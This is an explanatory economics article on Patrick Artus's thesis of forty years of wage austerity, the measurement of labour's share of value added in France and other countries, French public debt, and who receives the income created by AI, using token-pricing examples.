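# Patrick Artus on AI, wages, inequality and who gets the gains

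## What does Patrick Artus mean by forty years of wage austerity?

Patrick Artus is a French economist who has argued for years that workers in rich countries are paid less than their productivity warrants. He uses "wage austerity" to mean a long period in which pay rises more slowly than labour productivity, or output per hour worked. He makes this argument in his 2020 book, *40 ans d'austérité salariale* ("Forty years of wage austerity"), and extends it to inflation, interest rates and government debt.

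Artus has spent his career as an insider. According to *Patrick Artus* (2025), a profile by Ipsos, the polling company on whose board he sits, he started in 1975 as a forecaster at INSEE, the French statistics institute, and in 1980 worked at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He ran research at the bank Natixis for twenty years, then became its chief economist, and he sat for many years on the council that advises French prime ministers on economics. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Patrick Artus* also lists twelve years as a director of the oil company TotalEnergies.

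Two years before the book on wage austerity, Artus and the journalist Marie-Paule Virard published *Et si les salariés se révoltaient ?* ("What if the workers revolted?"). According to Confrontations Europe's *Plaidoyer en faveur d'un capitalisme européen* (2018), it is about the unease of employees in OECD countries who feel they have lost out from globalisation. Artus and Virard also wrote *La dernière chance du capitalisme* (2021) and *La France réinventée* (2025). Marty (2026), in *Entretien avec Patrick Artus*, describes the 2025 book as dealing with Europe's economic weaknesses, including France's.

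Artus is now senior economic adviser to Ossiam, an asset manager, and publishes short notes there. *Où conduit l'absence de contrôle du taux d'endettement public en France* (Artus and Gravet, 2026) carries a notice labelling it a marketing communication. According to the notice, the document falls outside the rules meant to secure independent financial research, and its authors may trade the securities concerned before it appears. The notes are the opinions of an adviser to a firm that sells investments, so their charts and arithmetic deserve checking, though none of this makes the analysis wrong.

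### What the labour share measures

Value added is what a firm or an economy produces minus the goods and services it buys from others. A bakery that sells €500,000 of bread and spends €200,000 on flour, electricity and other supplies has a value added of €300,000. If €195,000 of that goes to the people who work there, the labour share is 65%. Most of the rest goes to capital, which covers interest, profits and the cost of replacing worn-out ovens.

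Public debate often confuses this with how firms divide their profits. Piton and Vatan, in *Le partage de la valeur ajoutée*, cite an Oxfam report on the companies in France's CAC 40 share index, which between 2009 and 2016 paid 67% of their profits to shareholders, kept 27% for investment and gave 5% to employees as bonuses. Those percentages cover only the profits left after wages, so a firm could give all its profit to shareholders and still have a high labour share.

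The link with productivity is simple arithmetic. Divide total pay and total value added by the number of hours worked, and the labour share becomes

labour share = real hourly pay ÷ labour productivity,

as long as the same price index deflates both. When the two grow at the same rate, the share stays where it is. When pay lags, the share falls, and small gaps compound. Take an invented case in which productivity grows 1.5% a year and real pay 1%, for 40 years. Productivity ends 81% higher and pay 49% higher. A labour share that began at 65% ends at 65 × 1.49 ÷ 1.81, or about 53%. Workers in this example are much better off than their parents were, which is why wage austerity can go on for decades without anyone's pay falling.

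Whether a lower labour share increases inequality between households depends on who owns the capital. Suppose, again for illustration, that the best-off tenth of households earn 25% of all pay and own 60% of capital. With a labour share of 65%, they receive about 37% of total income. With a labour share of 53%, they receive about 41%, even though the distribution of pay and wealth hasn't changed. If everyone owned capital in proportion to their pay, the same fall wouldn't affect inequality between households. The labour share also doesn't capture inequality among workers. Timbeau (2026) points out in *Une part des salaires dans la valeur ajoutée élevée en 2025* that a trader with a large bonus and a maintenance worker on a precarious contract both count as labour.

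### The claim in the 2020 book

Accounts of the book differ slightly on when wage austerity began. Odile Jacob's *40 Years of Wage Austerity* (2020), the publisher's summary, dates it to the beginning of the 1980s. Melchior's *40 ans d'austérité salariale* (2020), a reading note from a French site for economics teaching and the fullest account, dates it to the late 1970s, but also quotes Artus dating workers' loss of bargaining power (their ability to obtain higher pay from employers) to the early 1980s. The main figures in Melchior's account start only in 1990, which matters more than this disagreement.

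On those figures, real pay rose 23% between 1990 and 2019 while productivity rose 49%, both measured per worker rather than per hour. That is roughly 0.7% a year against 1.4%, a wider gap than in the invented case above. If the figures are right, a labour share of 65% would drop to about 54% in twenty-nine years. That would be a very large fall, and economists dispute whether the measured share has moved anything like as much. Artus names Britain, Spain, Germany and Japan among the countries where pay lagged. He attributes the lag to workers' loss of bargaining power, caused partly by weaker unions and shareholders' demands for higher returns.

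Artus does not think France and Italy had wage austerity, strictly speaking, because pay there kept roughly in step with productivity. He says French workers felt squeezed because energy became more expensive and house prices rose 60% more than wages between 1998 and 2019.

### From weak pay to high debt

Most of the book's original ideas concern what Artus thinks followed from weak pay. He describes three steps, each of which made the next possible.

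The first runs from pay to prices. Firms set prices largely by reference to unit labour cost, the pay that goes into one unit of output, which rises at the growth rate of money wages minus that of productivity. If money wages rise 2% a year and productivity 1.5%, unit labour cost rises only 0.5%, and inflation can stay very low. Summaries of the book don't mention that the labour share falls only if firms keep some of this saving. If they pass all of it on to customers, prices rise 0.5%, real pay rises 1.5%, and the labour share stays the same. If they raise prices by 1% and keep the difference, real pay rises 1% and the share shrinks. A euro saved on wages can't both lower prices and raise profits, so Artus's account holds only if money wages slowed enough for some of each.

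Low inflation then allows a central bank whose main duty is stable prices to hold interest rates close to zero for years without failing in that duty.

Finally, low interest rates make debt easier to carry. Governments with small interest bills can run deficits, which they use to fund transfers and tax cuts that support the spending wages do not. Households borrow too. Workers on modest pay can get cheap mortgages, while richer families earn little on their savings but own property that rises in value. Artus thinks voters accept this arrangement because hardly anyone loses on every count, but he considers it a dangerous way to keep social peace. As Melchior reports the argument, low rates also inflate asset prices, keep inefficient "zombie" firms alive, reduce banks' profits, and remove the fear of rising borrowing costs that used to restrain finance ministers.

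Artus calls the whole pattern "Japanization". When he wrote, the purchasing power of Japan's average wage had stagnated for twenty years, monetary policy was extremely loose, and public debt stood at 235% of GDP. IPP's *Comprendre la stagnation séculaire* (2021) instead treats Japan's near-zero inflation, cheap borrowing and heavy debt as a case of secular stagnation, meaning lasting weak growth that very low interest rates fail to cure. Japan had increased its money supply tenfold with almost no visible effect on prices.

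Artus recognizes that the future path of interest rates depends on why they are low. They could stay low even as wages recover if the cause is excess global saving or low returns on new investment. But if wage austerity has kept rates low by holding down inflation, they will rise when it ends.

His warning of a debt crisis rests on the second possibility. Suppose pay starts to grow faster than productivity. Unit labour costs climb, firms raise prices, and central banks respond with higher interest rates. What that does to a government follows from the standard formula for public debt:

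yearly change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio − primary surplus.

The growth rate is that of GDP in money terms, and the primary surplus is the budget balance before interest payments. A country with debt of 100% of GDP, an interest rate of 1% and growth of 3% can run a primary deficit of 2% of GDP indefinitely without raising its debt ratio. If inflation lifts growth to 5% and the central bank's response takes the interest rate to 7%, the same country needs a primary surplus of 2%, which requires spending cuts or tax rises worth four points of GDP. Inflation alone would have helped the debtor, but the harm comes from interest rates rising by more than inflation. That is why Artus wanted central banks to raise rates very slowly, and why he feared that they might never dare to raise them at all.

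### Did wages end the era of cheap money?

High inflation tested the chain within two years of the book. Gaffard and Saraceno, in *Faire face à l'inflation*, reported that annual inflation had reached 7.9% in the United States, 5.8% in the euro area and 4.1% in France by February 2022. They expected the war in Ukraine to push prices up further through raw materials and food. Governments then faced much the same dilemma that Artus had described. Grjebine (2022) asked whether governments should raise wages to protect purchasing power, at the risk of feeding inflation, and whether fighting inflation would make very high public debts harder to manage.

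Wages, however, had not started the inflation. Heyer and Timbeau, forecasting for the French research institute OFCE, saw only a limited risk of a wage-price loop, and expected wage rises in 2023 and 2024 to fall short of inflation everywhere in the industrialised world except the United States. Timbeau's later figures are stronger evidence because they record what happened. The inflation that followed 2022 sharply reduced the labour share in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and reduced it much less in France. If pay had been pulling prices up, the share should have risen. The figures do not rule out that wages prolonged inflation as they caught up, but the historical evidence for this also looks thin. Godin (2022), in *Le FMI confirme que la « boucle prix-salaires » est d'abord un récit conservateur*, reports an International Monetary Fund study that found it almost impossible to identify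 a lasting upward effect of pay on prices.

This weakens one part of the theory. Artus had presented low pay growth as what kept inflation down, but inflation returned while pay was still lagging. Wage austerity was therefore not enough to guarantee stable prices, and an energy shock could end low interest rates without workers gaining anything. Central banks also proved bolder than he had feared, and raised rates from 2022. The later links in the theory held up better. Higher inflation did bring higher interest rates, and these have outlasted the first shock. In August 2026, Jourdin (2026), in *Dette publique*, reported American thirty-year rates above 5% and French ten-year rates above 4%. Even in Japan, the country Japanization is named after, the ten-year rate was close to 3%.

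### What Artus says now about French debt

The last link is under most strain in France. *Dette publique* (Egon, 2026) reports that the country's public debt had reached €3,536 billion, or 117.5% of GDP. In their note of 5 October 2026, Artus and his research assistant Isabelle Gravet put the 2025 primary deficit at 2.9% of GDP. They calculate that, with long-term interest rates well above growth, France would need a primary surplus of 3.2% to keep the debt ratio stable. Together, the two figures imply that the ratio rises by about six points a year.

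The calculation is correct, but it probably exaggerates the immediate danger. Artus and Gravet compare growth with the current market rate on ten-year bonds, but the French state pays that rate only on new borrowing. It still pays less interest on bonds it issued when rates were low. As those bonds fall due, France gradually approaches the pace of six points a year.

They see four ways in which this could go:

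- Investors, attracted by the high yield, come back. The gap between French and German rates settles at a high level, and France avoids a crisis but starves its economy of investment.
- The gap keeps widening until the European Central Bank buys French bonds through its Transmission Protection Instrument, a scheme that in principle requires the country to correct its deficits. Artus and Gravet expect lenient terms, because France is large and can threaten to default.
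- Buyers desert French bonds and the state has to impose austerity at once, as Spain did from 2010. Spain suffered a long slump and then recovered strongly, partly because wage restraint had made it more competitive.
- A new government tries to spend its way to growth, with higher wages and benefits among its tools. In a country that has lost so much industry, they argue, most of the extra demand would go on imports.

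The note thus says that Spain held wages down on its way to recovery and that a French government would take a serious risk by raising them. That fits the 2020 warning. It fits less easily with the idea that wage austerity built up the debt in the first place, since Artus had said that France was an exception to it. Wage austerity could still have contributed to French debt through the euro, because pay restraint in Germany or Spain helped keep inflation low across the currency area and so lowered the French government's borrowing rate. But French governments still chose to take on the debt that other countries' wage restraint allowed.

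Investors have lately been watching politics. On 22 October, Reuters' *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026) put France's ten-year yield at 5.11% and the gap with Germany at nearly 1.74 points, the widest since November 2011. It cited doubts about the public finances, street protests, difficulty passing a budget and the coming presidential election. *Le taux d'emprunt français recule, les marchés regardent 2027 de plus près* (Montor, 2026) reported that by 2 December the yield had fallen to 4.59% and the gap to 1.27 points, as investors came to see the election as less of a risk. Euronews' *French bonds rally as pro-business David Lisnard gains in presidential polls* (2026) attributed the rally to one candidate's rise in the polls. The gap narrowed by nearly half a point in six weeks, far faster than pay could have moved it.

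## Has labour's share of income really fallen, and is technology to blame?

Artus's argument that weak pay leads to high debt begins with a falling labour share, which he was measuring long before he wrote about wage austerity. In *Partage de la valeur ajoutée*, a 1997 report for the council that advises French prime ministers, Artus and Cohen (1998) found that labour's share in French firms dropped by about 7.5 points between 1982 and 1989 and then levelled off. The drop more than cancelled workers' gains in the 1970s.

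Their explanation starts with the oil shocks. French wages tended to follow consumer prices, so higher oil prices pushed up pay just as productivity growth slowed, and the labour share rose until 1982. Firms responded by replacing workers with machines, and kept doing so after wage growth slowed. Unemployment rose, which weakened employees' bargaining power. High real interest rates and the spread of American and British targets for shareholder returns gave firms further reasons to keep their margins up.

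Technology played a definite but smaller part in this account. Artus and Cohen assumed that machines make skilled workers more productive, as computers do for engineers, but compete with unskilled workers, as when entryphones replace concierges. On that assumption, they estimated technical progress at nearly 2.5% a year for skilled work and 0.5% for unskilled work. Industrial firms shed unskilled workers, and most of the savings went to profits and the rest to skilled employees. But they still thought unemployment mattered most, because the United States had seen just as much new technology without any break in its labour share. Robert Boyer and Jean-Philippe Cotis, who commented on the report, considered the evidence for a technological bias against unskilled workers weak.

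*La déformation du partage de la valeur ajoutée aux États-Unis*, a note from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), reports that the US wage share stayed around 63% from 1948 to 2001 and then fell by nearly six points. A stable American share can therefore no longer be cited as evidence that technology is not to blame.

### From weak unions to dominant firms

By 2020 Artus had made bargaining power central to his explanation. Melchior's summary of the book on wage austerity lists many causes, the oldest dating from around 1980. Free-market economists such as Milton Friedman argued that unions were monopolies that priced people out of work, and some governments were persuaded. Union membership fell. Shareholders wanted higher returns, free trade pushed firms to compete by cutting labour costs, and central banks made stable prices their main goal. Artus adds some newer causes. Large firms dominate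 hiring in many local labour markets and can hold down pay. Workers also change jobs less often, perhaps because they fear unemployment, so firms have less need to outbid each other.

Forty years of weak pay would be hard to explain by shareholders' demands alone. Artus and Cohen noted in 1997 that investors were judging firms against stock market returns of about 15% a year, far above interest rates. To earn that much, a firm cuts its running costs and drops its less profitable projects. Under Cobb-Douglas, the production function economists most often assume, the labour share falls at first but returns to its old level as capital becomes scarcer. A permanent fall needs a more lasting cause, which could be market power.

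Suppose a firm pays €65 in wages for every €100 of value added. If weak competition lets it raise prices until value added reaches €105, with no extra work, the labour share falls to 62% even though nobody's pay has been cut. The extra €5, which customers pay, is a rent, meaning income above what the firm needs to stay in business. Artus also claims that market concentration slows productivity growth, which is plausible because firms sheltered from rivals have less reason to innovate. If he is right, the labour share understates what workers lose, because it doesn't change when wages and productivity grow at the same slow rate.

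### The disappearing middle

Artus's later work discusses technology mainly in connection with the kinds of jobs on offer. *Quelles conditions pour que le fonctionnement du marché du travail*, a 2015 paper for the Cercle des économistes (a group of French economists), describes job polarisation, in which the labour market splits into highly skilled and low-skilled jobs. Artus attributed this to the changing mix of industries. Manufacturing, which had offered jobs in the middle, was shrinking, while finance and business services were adding jobs at the top and shops and household services were adding them at the bottom.

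He then asked whether digital technology, including robots, would recreate middle jobs or destroy more of them. He feared it would destroy more, and not only in factories. Among the workers exposed, he listed middle managers in finance, auditors, consultants, and transport and hotel staff. He thought a country would have to rebuild its industry or raise the quality of its personal services to create new middle jobs.

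In a 2018 interview with Confrontations Europe, Artus said that globalisation did not explain everything. He said people were also buying fewer industrial products, and robots were already taking over repetitive jobs, which tend to be mid-level.

Polarisation makes workers more unequal, but it need not shift any income to capital. If a technician earning €2,500 a month becomes a delivery driver on €1,700 while an engineer gets a rise of €800, total pay hasn't changed. Artus argues that the two are linked because very flexible forms of work weaken bargaining power and the loss of middle jobs itself tilts income towards profits. Timbeau (2025) offers a partial test in *Une part des salaires dans la VA élevée en 2025 en France*. He recalculated the labour share in six euro-area countries with every industry kept at its 1995 weight, so that only changes within industries could move it. The result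 generally stayed close to the actual share. In the Netherlands, the biggest exception, the changing mix of industries had raised labour's share by 3.5 points. The decline of manufacturing therefore explains little of the change in the labour share, although this test would miss a shift from middle to low-skilled jobs within an industry.

*Et si les salariés se révoltaient ?*, the 2018 book with Virard, adds a complaint about who bears risk. In the traditional bargain, shareholders bear a firm's risks and employees accept lower but steadier pay. Artus argued in the interview that flexible working had moved much of the risk onto employees, while shareholders still collected the reward for bearing it. Capital was earning 12% a year when governments could borrow at 1%.

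Bongiovanni (2018), in *What if employees revolted?*, a review of the book, reports two more of its figures. Incomes stagnated for 70% of households in developed countries between 2005 and 2014, and unemployment among low-skilled workers reached 17%. The household figure comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. *The great income stagnation* (2016) states the finding more precisely. In 25 advanced economies, about two-thirds of households had lower real income from wages and capital in 2014 than households at the same point in the distribution had in 2005. Between 1993 and 2005, fewer than 2% had flat or falling incomes. The change is striking, but the later period includes the financial crisis. Because the measure combines wages and capital income, it is evidence of stagnation but doesn't show whether profits grew at the expense of pay.

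The claim about risk fits France poorly. *The Distribution of Income Generated in France Between Labour and Capital* (Gendre and Thommen, 2025), a study for the French Treasury, reports that value added fell by 3.9% between 2008 and 2009 while the wage bill fell by only 1.2%, so profits absorbed most of the loss. Employees did worse in 2022 and 2023, when pay lagged behind inflation. A fairly steady wage bill can also hide job losses among temporary workers in a recession. French returns also look lower than 12%. Timbeau puts the return on productive capital in 2023 at 8.2% in France, where it has been falling since the early 2000s, compared with 9.3% in Germany and 19.2% in the Netherlands.

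Bongiovanni largely accepts Artus and Virard's diagnosis but disagrees with them about "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's theory that dying activities give way to more productive ones. They doubt that it still works, while Bongiovanni thinks it does, but that the new jobs appear in other places and sectors, and too slowly to help the people who lost the old ones.

### How the French share both fell and rose

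In *La répartition de la valeur ajoutée*, a 2023 note from the left-wing group Économistes atterrés, Dallery, Harribey and colleagues estimate that labour's share of value added in France has fallen by four to five percentage points since the early 1970s. Timbeau (2026) finds that the French share rose from 1995 to 2020 and is the highest of the six countries. Both studies use official national accounts.

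Much of the difference comes from depreciation, the wearing out of buildings, machines and software. Gross value added includes the money needed to replace them, and net value added leaves it out. The earlier bakery had €300,000 of gross value added and a labour share of 65%. If it needs €45,000 a year to replace worn-out equipment, labour's share of net value added is 76%. If new ovens with electronic controls wear out faster and the bill rises to €60,000, the owner has less left over. Labour's net share then rises to 81%, even though wages and the gross share haven't changed.

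The same thing has happened to French companies. Dallery and colleagues calculate that depreciation rose from 15.2% of their gross value added in 1971 to 20.5% in 2022, partly because computers and software have shorter lives than traditional equipment. The change in labour's share up to 2022 then depends on both the measure and the starting year. These are the changes in percentage points that follow from their figures for non-financial companies:

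| Starting year | Share of gross value added | Share of net value added |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | −3.6 | +0.9 |
| 1981 | −8.1 | −5.8 |
| 1991 | +0.4 | +4.3 |
| 2001 | +1.8 | +4.3 |

Dallery and colleagues prefer the gross measure because money set aside for depreciation goes to the owners of capital. It does, but owners who spend it replacing a broken machine are no richer than before. The net measure is better for judging who gains, though it depends on statisticians' estimates of how long equipment lasts. On that measure the two sides are close, with both the Économistes atterrés' figures and Timbeau's showing labour's share rising since the 1990s.

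The starting year matters even more. Labour's share was near its peak in 1981, so anyone who counts forty years of austerity from about 1980 will find a large French loss on either measure. By 1991 the fall was over. Gendre and Thommen start in 1990 because oil shocks and wage and price freezes distorted the previous two decades. They find a gross share of 66.1% in 1990, 65.0% in 2007, 68.1% in 2017 and 67.3% in 2023. Labour's share in France has not returned to its 1981 level, but it did not fall overall between 1990 and 2019, the years covered by Artus's main figures. He is right to treat France as an exception for that period, though the share did fall in the 1980s, as he and Cohen documented.

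A smaller labour share doesn't always mean larger profits. According to Gendre and Thommen, French taxes on production rose by 130% between 1990 and 2007 while value added rose by only 90%, and firms seem to have protected their margins by holding pay rises below productivity gains. Government policy also contributed to the longer decline. Dallery and colleagues report that employers' social contributions, which count as part of pay, fell from 19.4% of companies' gross value added in 1983 to 14.2% in 2022 as governments granted more exemptions.

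Self-employed people complicate the calculation because their income mixes pay and profit. Studies of whole industries usually credit them with the average pay of employees in the same industry. In France this method credits the self-employed with €181 billion in wages, but they actually earned €138 billion in 2024. Timbeau therefore uses their recorded income, which reduces the rise in labour's share in France from 8.3 points to 4.4. In Spain, labour's share rises by nine points with the usual method but is flat in the 2026 study, which uses recorded income.

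Housing can also push the figure down. Statisticians treat homeowners as landlords who rent their homes to themselves, which adds a large income that includes no wages. French households consumed nearly €300 billion of housing services in 2024, equal to about 18% of value added outside real estate. When rents rise, labour's share of the whole economy falls, even if no employer pays out a smaller share of its income in wages. Timbeau excludes real estate, as well as public services, whose value added statisticians largely estimate from their costs. With all these choices, he puts the French share at 86.1% in 2023. Gendre and Thommen's figure for the same year is almost nineteen points lower, so comparing levels from different studies is nearly useless.

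None of these corrections deals with inequality among employees. Dallery and colleagues note that the best-paid 1% received 8% of private-sector pay in 2017, and argue that part of what top executives earn is profit paid out as salary. If so, the official figures overstate labour's share of income.

### The other countries

Artus's list of exceptions has shrunk. In 2015 he named France, Italy and Germany as countries that had not so far followed the American pattern. In the 2020 book he counted Germany among the countries where pay lagged, and in Melchior's summary of a later book on capitalism, written with Virard, France is the only exception left.

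Timbeau partly agrees in a 2026 study. From 1995 to 2025, labour's share fell in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, and rose in France and Italy. The rise in Italy may partly reflect self-employed people becoming employees, and Italy was also among the countries where the share dropped sharply during the inflation after 2022. Measures differ for Germany, where the French periodical *Cahiers français* (2025) reports a rise of 1.1 points since 1991. It also reports a fall of one point in the euro area since 1995, and falls of 6.8 points in the United States and 8.2 points in France between 1980 and 2025. All of France's decline came before 1990.

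These figures are hard to square with the wide gap between pay and productivity in Artus's book, which implies a fall of about eleven points since 1990. The 1997 report suggests how both could be true. Leaving aside changes in self-employment, it breaks the labour share down roughly as follows:

labour share = (real pay ÷ productivity) × (1 + employers' contribution rate) × (consumer prices ÷ output prices).

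Real pay usually means what wages will buy in the shops, while productivity counts everything firms produce, including machinery. If consumer prices rise faster than the prices of output as a whole, pay falls behind productivity even though the labour share stays the same. Consumer prices would have had to rise about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than output prices for 29 years to explain the whole gap in Artus's figures. That is a large difference, but even half of it would explain nearly half the gap. Employees would still have been right to feel that their pay bought less than they could have expected from their extra output, but their employers wouldn't have received all the difference.

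### Machines or bargaining power?

Artus gives no percentages, but he clearly puts more weight on power than on technology. He put unemployment first in 1997 and bargaining power first in 2020. In 2018 he attributed only part of the loss of middle jobs to robots, and Melchior's list of the causes he gave in 2020 has no separate entry for technology.

The falling price of investment goods is a common explanation for a fall in labour's share, but a weaker one than it looks. *Cahiers français* mentions that it encourages firms to replace workers with machines. However, cheaper machines increase capital's share only if firms end up spending more on capital in total. Imagine a firm that spends €65 on labour and €35 on capital when the price of capital falls by 10%. If it uses 5% more capital and the same labour, labour's share rises to 66%. The firm would have to use more than 11% more capital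 for labour's share to fall. Timbeau notes that most economy-wide estimates find firms less responsive than this, so cheaper capital should by itself have raised labour's share. Robots that take over a task completely, as the entryphone did from the concierge, are a more serious threat because they reduce the need for labour however firms respond to prices.

Differences between countries support Artus's emphasis on power. French, German and American firms could all buy much the same computers and robots, yet their labour shares moved differently. Timbeau thinks the falls in Germany and the Netherlands probably reflect reforms that limited union power and spread flexible contracts. *Cahiers français* credits the French minimum wage and collective bargaining system with keeping labour's share stable. Neither account tests its explanation, and the French rise after 2007 was due in large part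 to the financial crisis, when firms kept their staff and profits shrank.

Tax avoidance also makes the comparison less reliable. Dallery and colleagues describe how a multinational can register its patents in Ireland and have its Irish subsidiary charge the French one for using them. This moves profit from France to Ireland, which lowers French value added and raises labour's share in France even if pay doesn't rise. Ireland's GDP grew by 34.8% in money terms in 2015, largely because companies moved such assets there. Some of the profit from technology in France may therefore be missing from the French figures.

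## Who receives the income that AI creates?

Artus treated technology as a secondary cause of weak pay, but AI has a larger place in his recent work. In *L'intelligence artificielle, un quatrième facteur de production*, Artus and Gravet (2026) call AI a fourth factor of production, beside capital, labour and energy, and ask who will receive the income it creates. They credit the idea to Kevin Warsh, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, but he was more cautious, calling AI only "potentially a new factor of production" in his 28 August speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026).

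### AI as an input that firms pay for

Treating AI as a factor of production means giving it its own line in a firm's costs:

total cost = capital + labour + energy + AI.

The AI line is the firm's spending on tokens. A token is a unit of text about four characters long, and many AI companies charge for each one that their models read or write. A firm that has a model read 400,000 characters of contracts therefore pays for about 100,000 tokens.

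Artus and Gravet think AI will probably account for a large share of total costs once the market settles. They write that the price of a token has roughly stabilised while use is growing enormously. Citing Warsh, they put the US market at more than $100 billion a year, up 500% in a year. But Warsh's figure was for the annualised sales of the two leading AI labs, so it includes their foreign customers and leaves out every other provider. Even if all of it were American spending, it would equal only about 0.3% of US GDP. Another sixfold rise would bring it to nearly 2%, so the forecast depends on very fast growth continuing for some time.

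AI investment is already much larger. Artus and Gravet report that it will reach $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $580 billion in the United States, or 1.8% of American GDP. They expect the American figure to rise to 2.5% of GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. These figures come from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The bank's economists assume that most of the increase in big technology companies' investment since 2022 is for AI. They admit this is hard to verify, but two other methods gave similar totals.

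Artus and Gravet think this spending shows that AI and capital are complements, meaning that firms using more of one want more of the other. They think AI and energy are complements too. Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and could use 3.2% in 2030. It is uncertain whether AI and labour are complements, because AI replaces workers in some industries and makes them more useful in others.

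Money spent on tokens ends up with the AI company's staff and shareholders, or with the businesses that sell it chips, computing power and electricity. How much each gets depends heavily on the price of a token.

### Cheap tokens and expensive tokens

Artus and Gravet expect the price of a token to settle close to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more token, if AI companies compete hard. If the market is an oligopoly, with a few sellers able to hold prices up, the price will also include a rent.

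A hypothetical firm has a value added of 100 and pays 65 of it in wages. AI takes over work that cost 20 in wages, and the tokens for it cost 5 to produce. The firm's output and prices stay the same.

| | Before AI | Tokens priced at 5 | Tokens priced at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 65 | 45 | 45 |
| Left for the firm's owners | 35 | 50 | 40 |
| Cost of producing the tokens | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| AI company's margin | 0 | 0 | 10 |
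| Wages as a share of the firm's value added | 65% | 47% | 53% |

At either price, workers lose 20 and owners of capital gain 15 after the cost of the tokens. At a price of 5, the whole gain goes to the firm that uses AI. Any other firm could buy tokens on the same terms, so this is a gain to capital in general. At a price of 15, the AI company takes two-thirds of the gain, so if there are only a few AI companies, most of the gain goes to a handful of dominant firms. A speaker at a committee hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, described automation and the concentration of the American AI industry as separate concerns, and said both weaken labour against capital.

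The labour share is a poor guide to which of these is happening. If producing tokens requires no staff, wages are 45% of the combined value added of the firm and its AI supplier at either token price. The firm's own labour share is higher when tokens are expensive, because buying them reduces its value added. Expensive tokens bought from American companies could therefore raise France's measured labour share without raising anyone's pay. The patent fees that multinationals pay to their Irish subsidiaries can have the same effect.

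Cheap tokens leave the firm with 15 that it could spend on pay, but employees need bargaining power to get any of it. Customers might get it instead if the firm's rivals also use AI and they all cut their prices. Artus and Gravet leave consumers off their list of possible winners, though Warsh includes them. Employees who keep their jobs would also benefit from lower prices as shoppers, but they would gain less at a token price of 15, which leaves only 5 for price cuts.

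The AI company's margin of 10 may not all be rent either, because marginal cost leaves out the expense of developing the model. If the company needs 7 to recover that expense, its rent is only 3, and at a price of 5 it could never afford to train another model. Warsh asked whether customers would pay more and more for the best models while the price of older ones fell to marginal cost. If so, both prices in the table could exist at once, and firms that can manage with an older model would keep most of the gain.

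The example also casts doubt on Artus and Gravet's claim that AI slows total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that increases in inputs do not explain. Economists often assume that AI raises total factor productivity. BNP Paribas, for instance, cites International Monetary Fund simulations in which rapid adoption adds 2.4% to it worldwide over ten years. Artus and Gravet argue that the extra output comes from using more capital, energy and AI. But the firm in the table produces the same output with 15 less of inputs when tokens cost 5, and with 5 less when they cost 15, so its total factor productivity rises in both cases. For a whole economy, their method also risks counting the same inputs twice, since AI companies use chips and electricity to produce tokens.

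### Four possible winners

Artus and Gravet name four groups that could benefit: companies that produce AI models, their suppliers, firms that use the models, and employees.

Model producers have the fastest-growing sales, but the Veblen Institute (2026), a French think tank, says in its introduction to an analysis by the economist Thomas Renault that companies developing AI are not profitable. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment since 2022 will total $1.8 trillion by the end of this year. If that equipment lasted six years on average, it would wear out at a rate of $300 billion a year, three times the two leading labs' token sales. The comparison is rough, since the equipment also serves other companies and products, but it suggests that much of any margin on tokens will go towards recovering costs.

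Suppliers of chips, memory and cloud computing have done better so far. According to Open's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026), Goldman Sachs finds that infrastructure companies are already making money from AI, while most companies investing in it are still waiting to. A chipmaker with few rivals can charge well above its own costs, so even the 5 in the example may include a rent, which competition among AI labs would not remove. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, adds that some established technology companies have privileged access to the inputs for AI and to the products through which it reaches customers, such as office software. It warns that their dominance could limit how far the gains spread.

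Firms that use AI have gained less. Delacroix (2026) reports in *Intelligence artificielle* that, in an analysis by the investment firm Apollo, 49% of executives had found that their AI investments cost more than they brought in. In research for France's central bank, Genre and Parpais found that more than two-thirds of firms in France with at least 20 employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026. The economic effects were still limited, though firms expected larger ones within three years.

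Falling token prices would help these firms, but they wouldn't show who gets the gains from AI. Estrada (2026), in *The Fed is watching AI token prices. Here’s why CFOs should, too*, points out that falling prices could mean businesses are getting more output for their money, or that models have become so alike that their producers can compete only on price. In the second case, customers gain from lower prices, while the investors who paid for the data centres may lose.

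AI may affect employees differently. Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects the highest earners to benefit first, according to Les Echos' *« L’IA va profiter d’abord aux plus gros salaires »* (2026). *Neuf caractéristiques de la période présente qui la rendent particulière* (2026), a note Artus directed for the Cercle des économistes in April, cites an estimate that AI could replace about 30% of tasks. These tend to be skilled tasks done by young people. For example, a senior lawyer might use AI to handle more cases and raise her fees, while her firm stops hiring juniors to do the research.

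### Profits and pay in the United States

Artus and Gravet look at the United States, where AI has developed fastest. They observe that profits have grown very strongly while employees' purchasing power has stagnated.

Other data for 2026 support both observations. Warsh reported that profits at the large companies in the S&P 500 had risen by more than 20% in a year. The BLS, the American labour statistics agency, found that real hourly compensation fell by 0.1% over the four quarters to the middle of 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that labour's share of output was 53.7% in the first quarter, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Productivity in that quarter was 2.8% higher than a year earlier. If productivity kept growing at that rate while real hourly pay stayed flat, and consumer prices rose in line with output prices, labour's share would fall by about another 1.5 percentage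 points each year.

It is much harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Some of the profit comes from building AI rather than using it. If a chipmaker spends $4 billion making chips and sells them to a cloud company for $10 billion, it records a $6 billion profit at once. The cloud company might spread its cost over five years and record only $2 billion of this in the first. Together they report $4 billion more profit that year, even if the chips haven't yet saved any labor. Artus and Gravet's chart shows gross profits, which normally means profits before depreciation, and on that measure the increase is the full $6 billion.

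Furman (2026), in *Les deux moteurs du boom de l'IA*, finds that AI's main economic effect so far has been to raise demand. In simulations with the Federal Reserve's economic model, data centre construction raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when combined with the stock market boom. Signs of higher productivity were small and debatable. Furman's estimates imply that if both booms ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. Some of the profits that Artus and Gravet observe would presumably disappear too. Artus's April note compared American share prices with those of 2000, just before the internet bubble burst.

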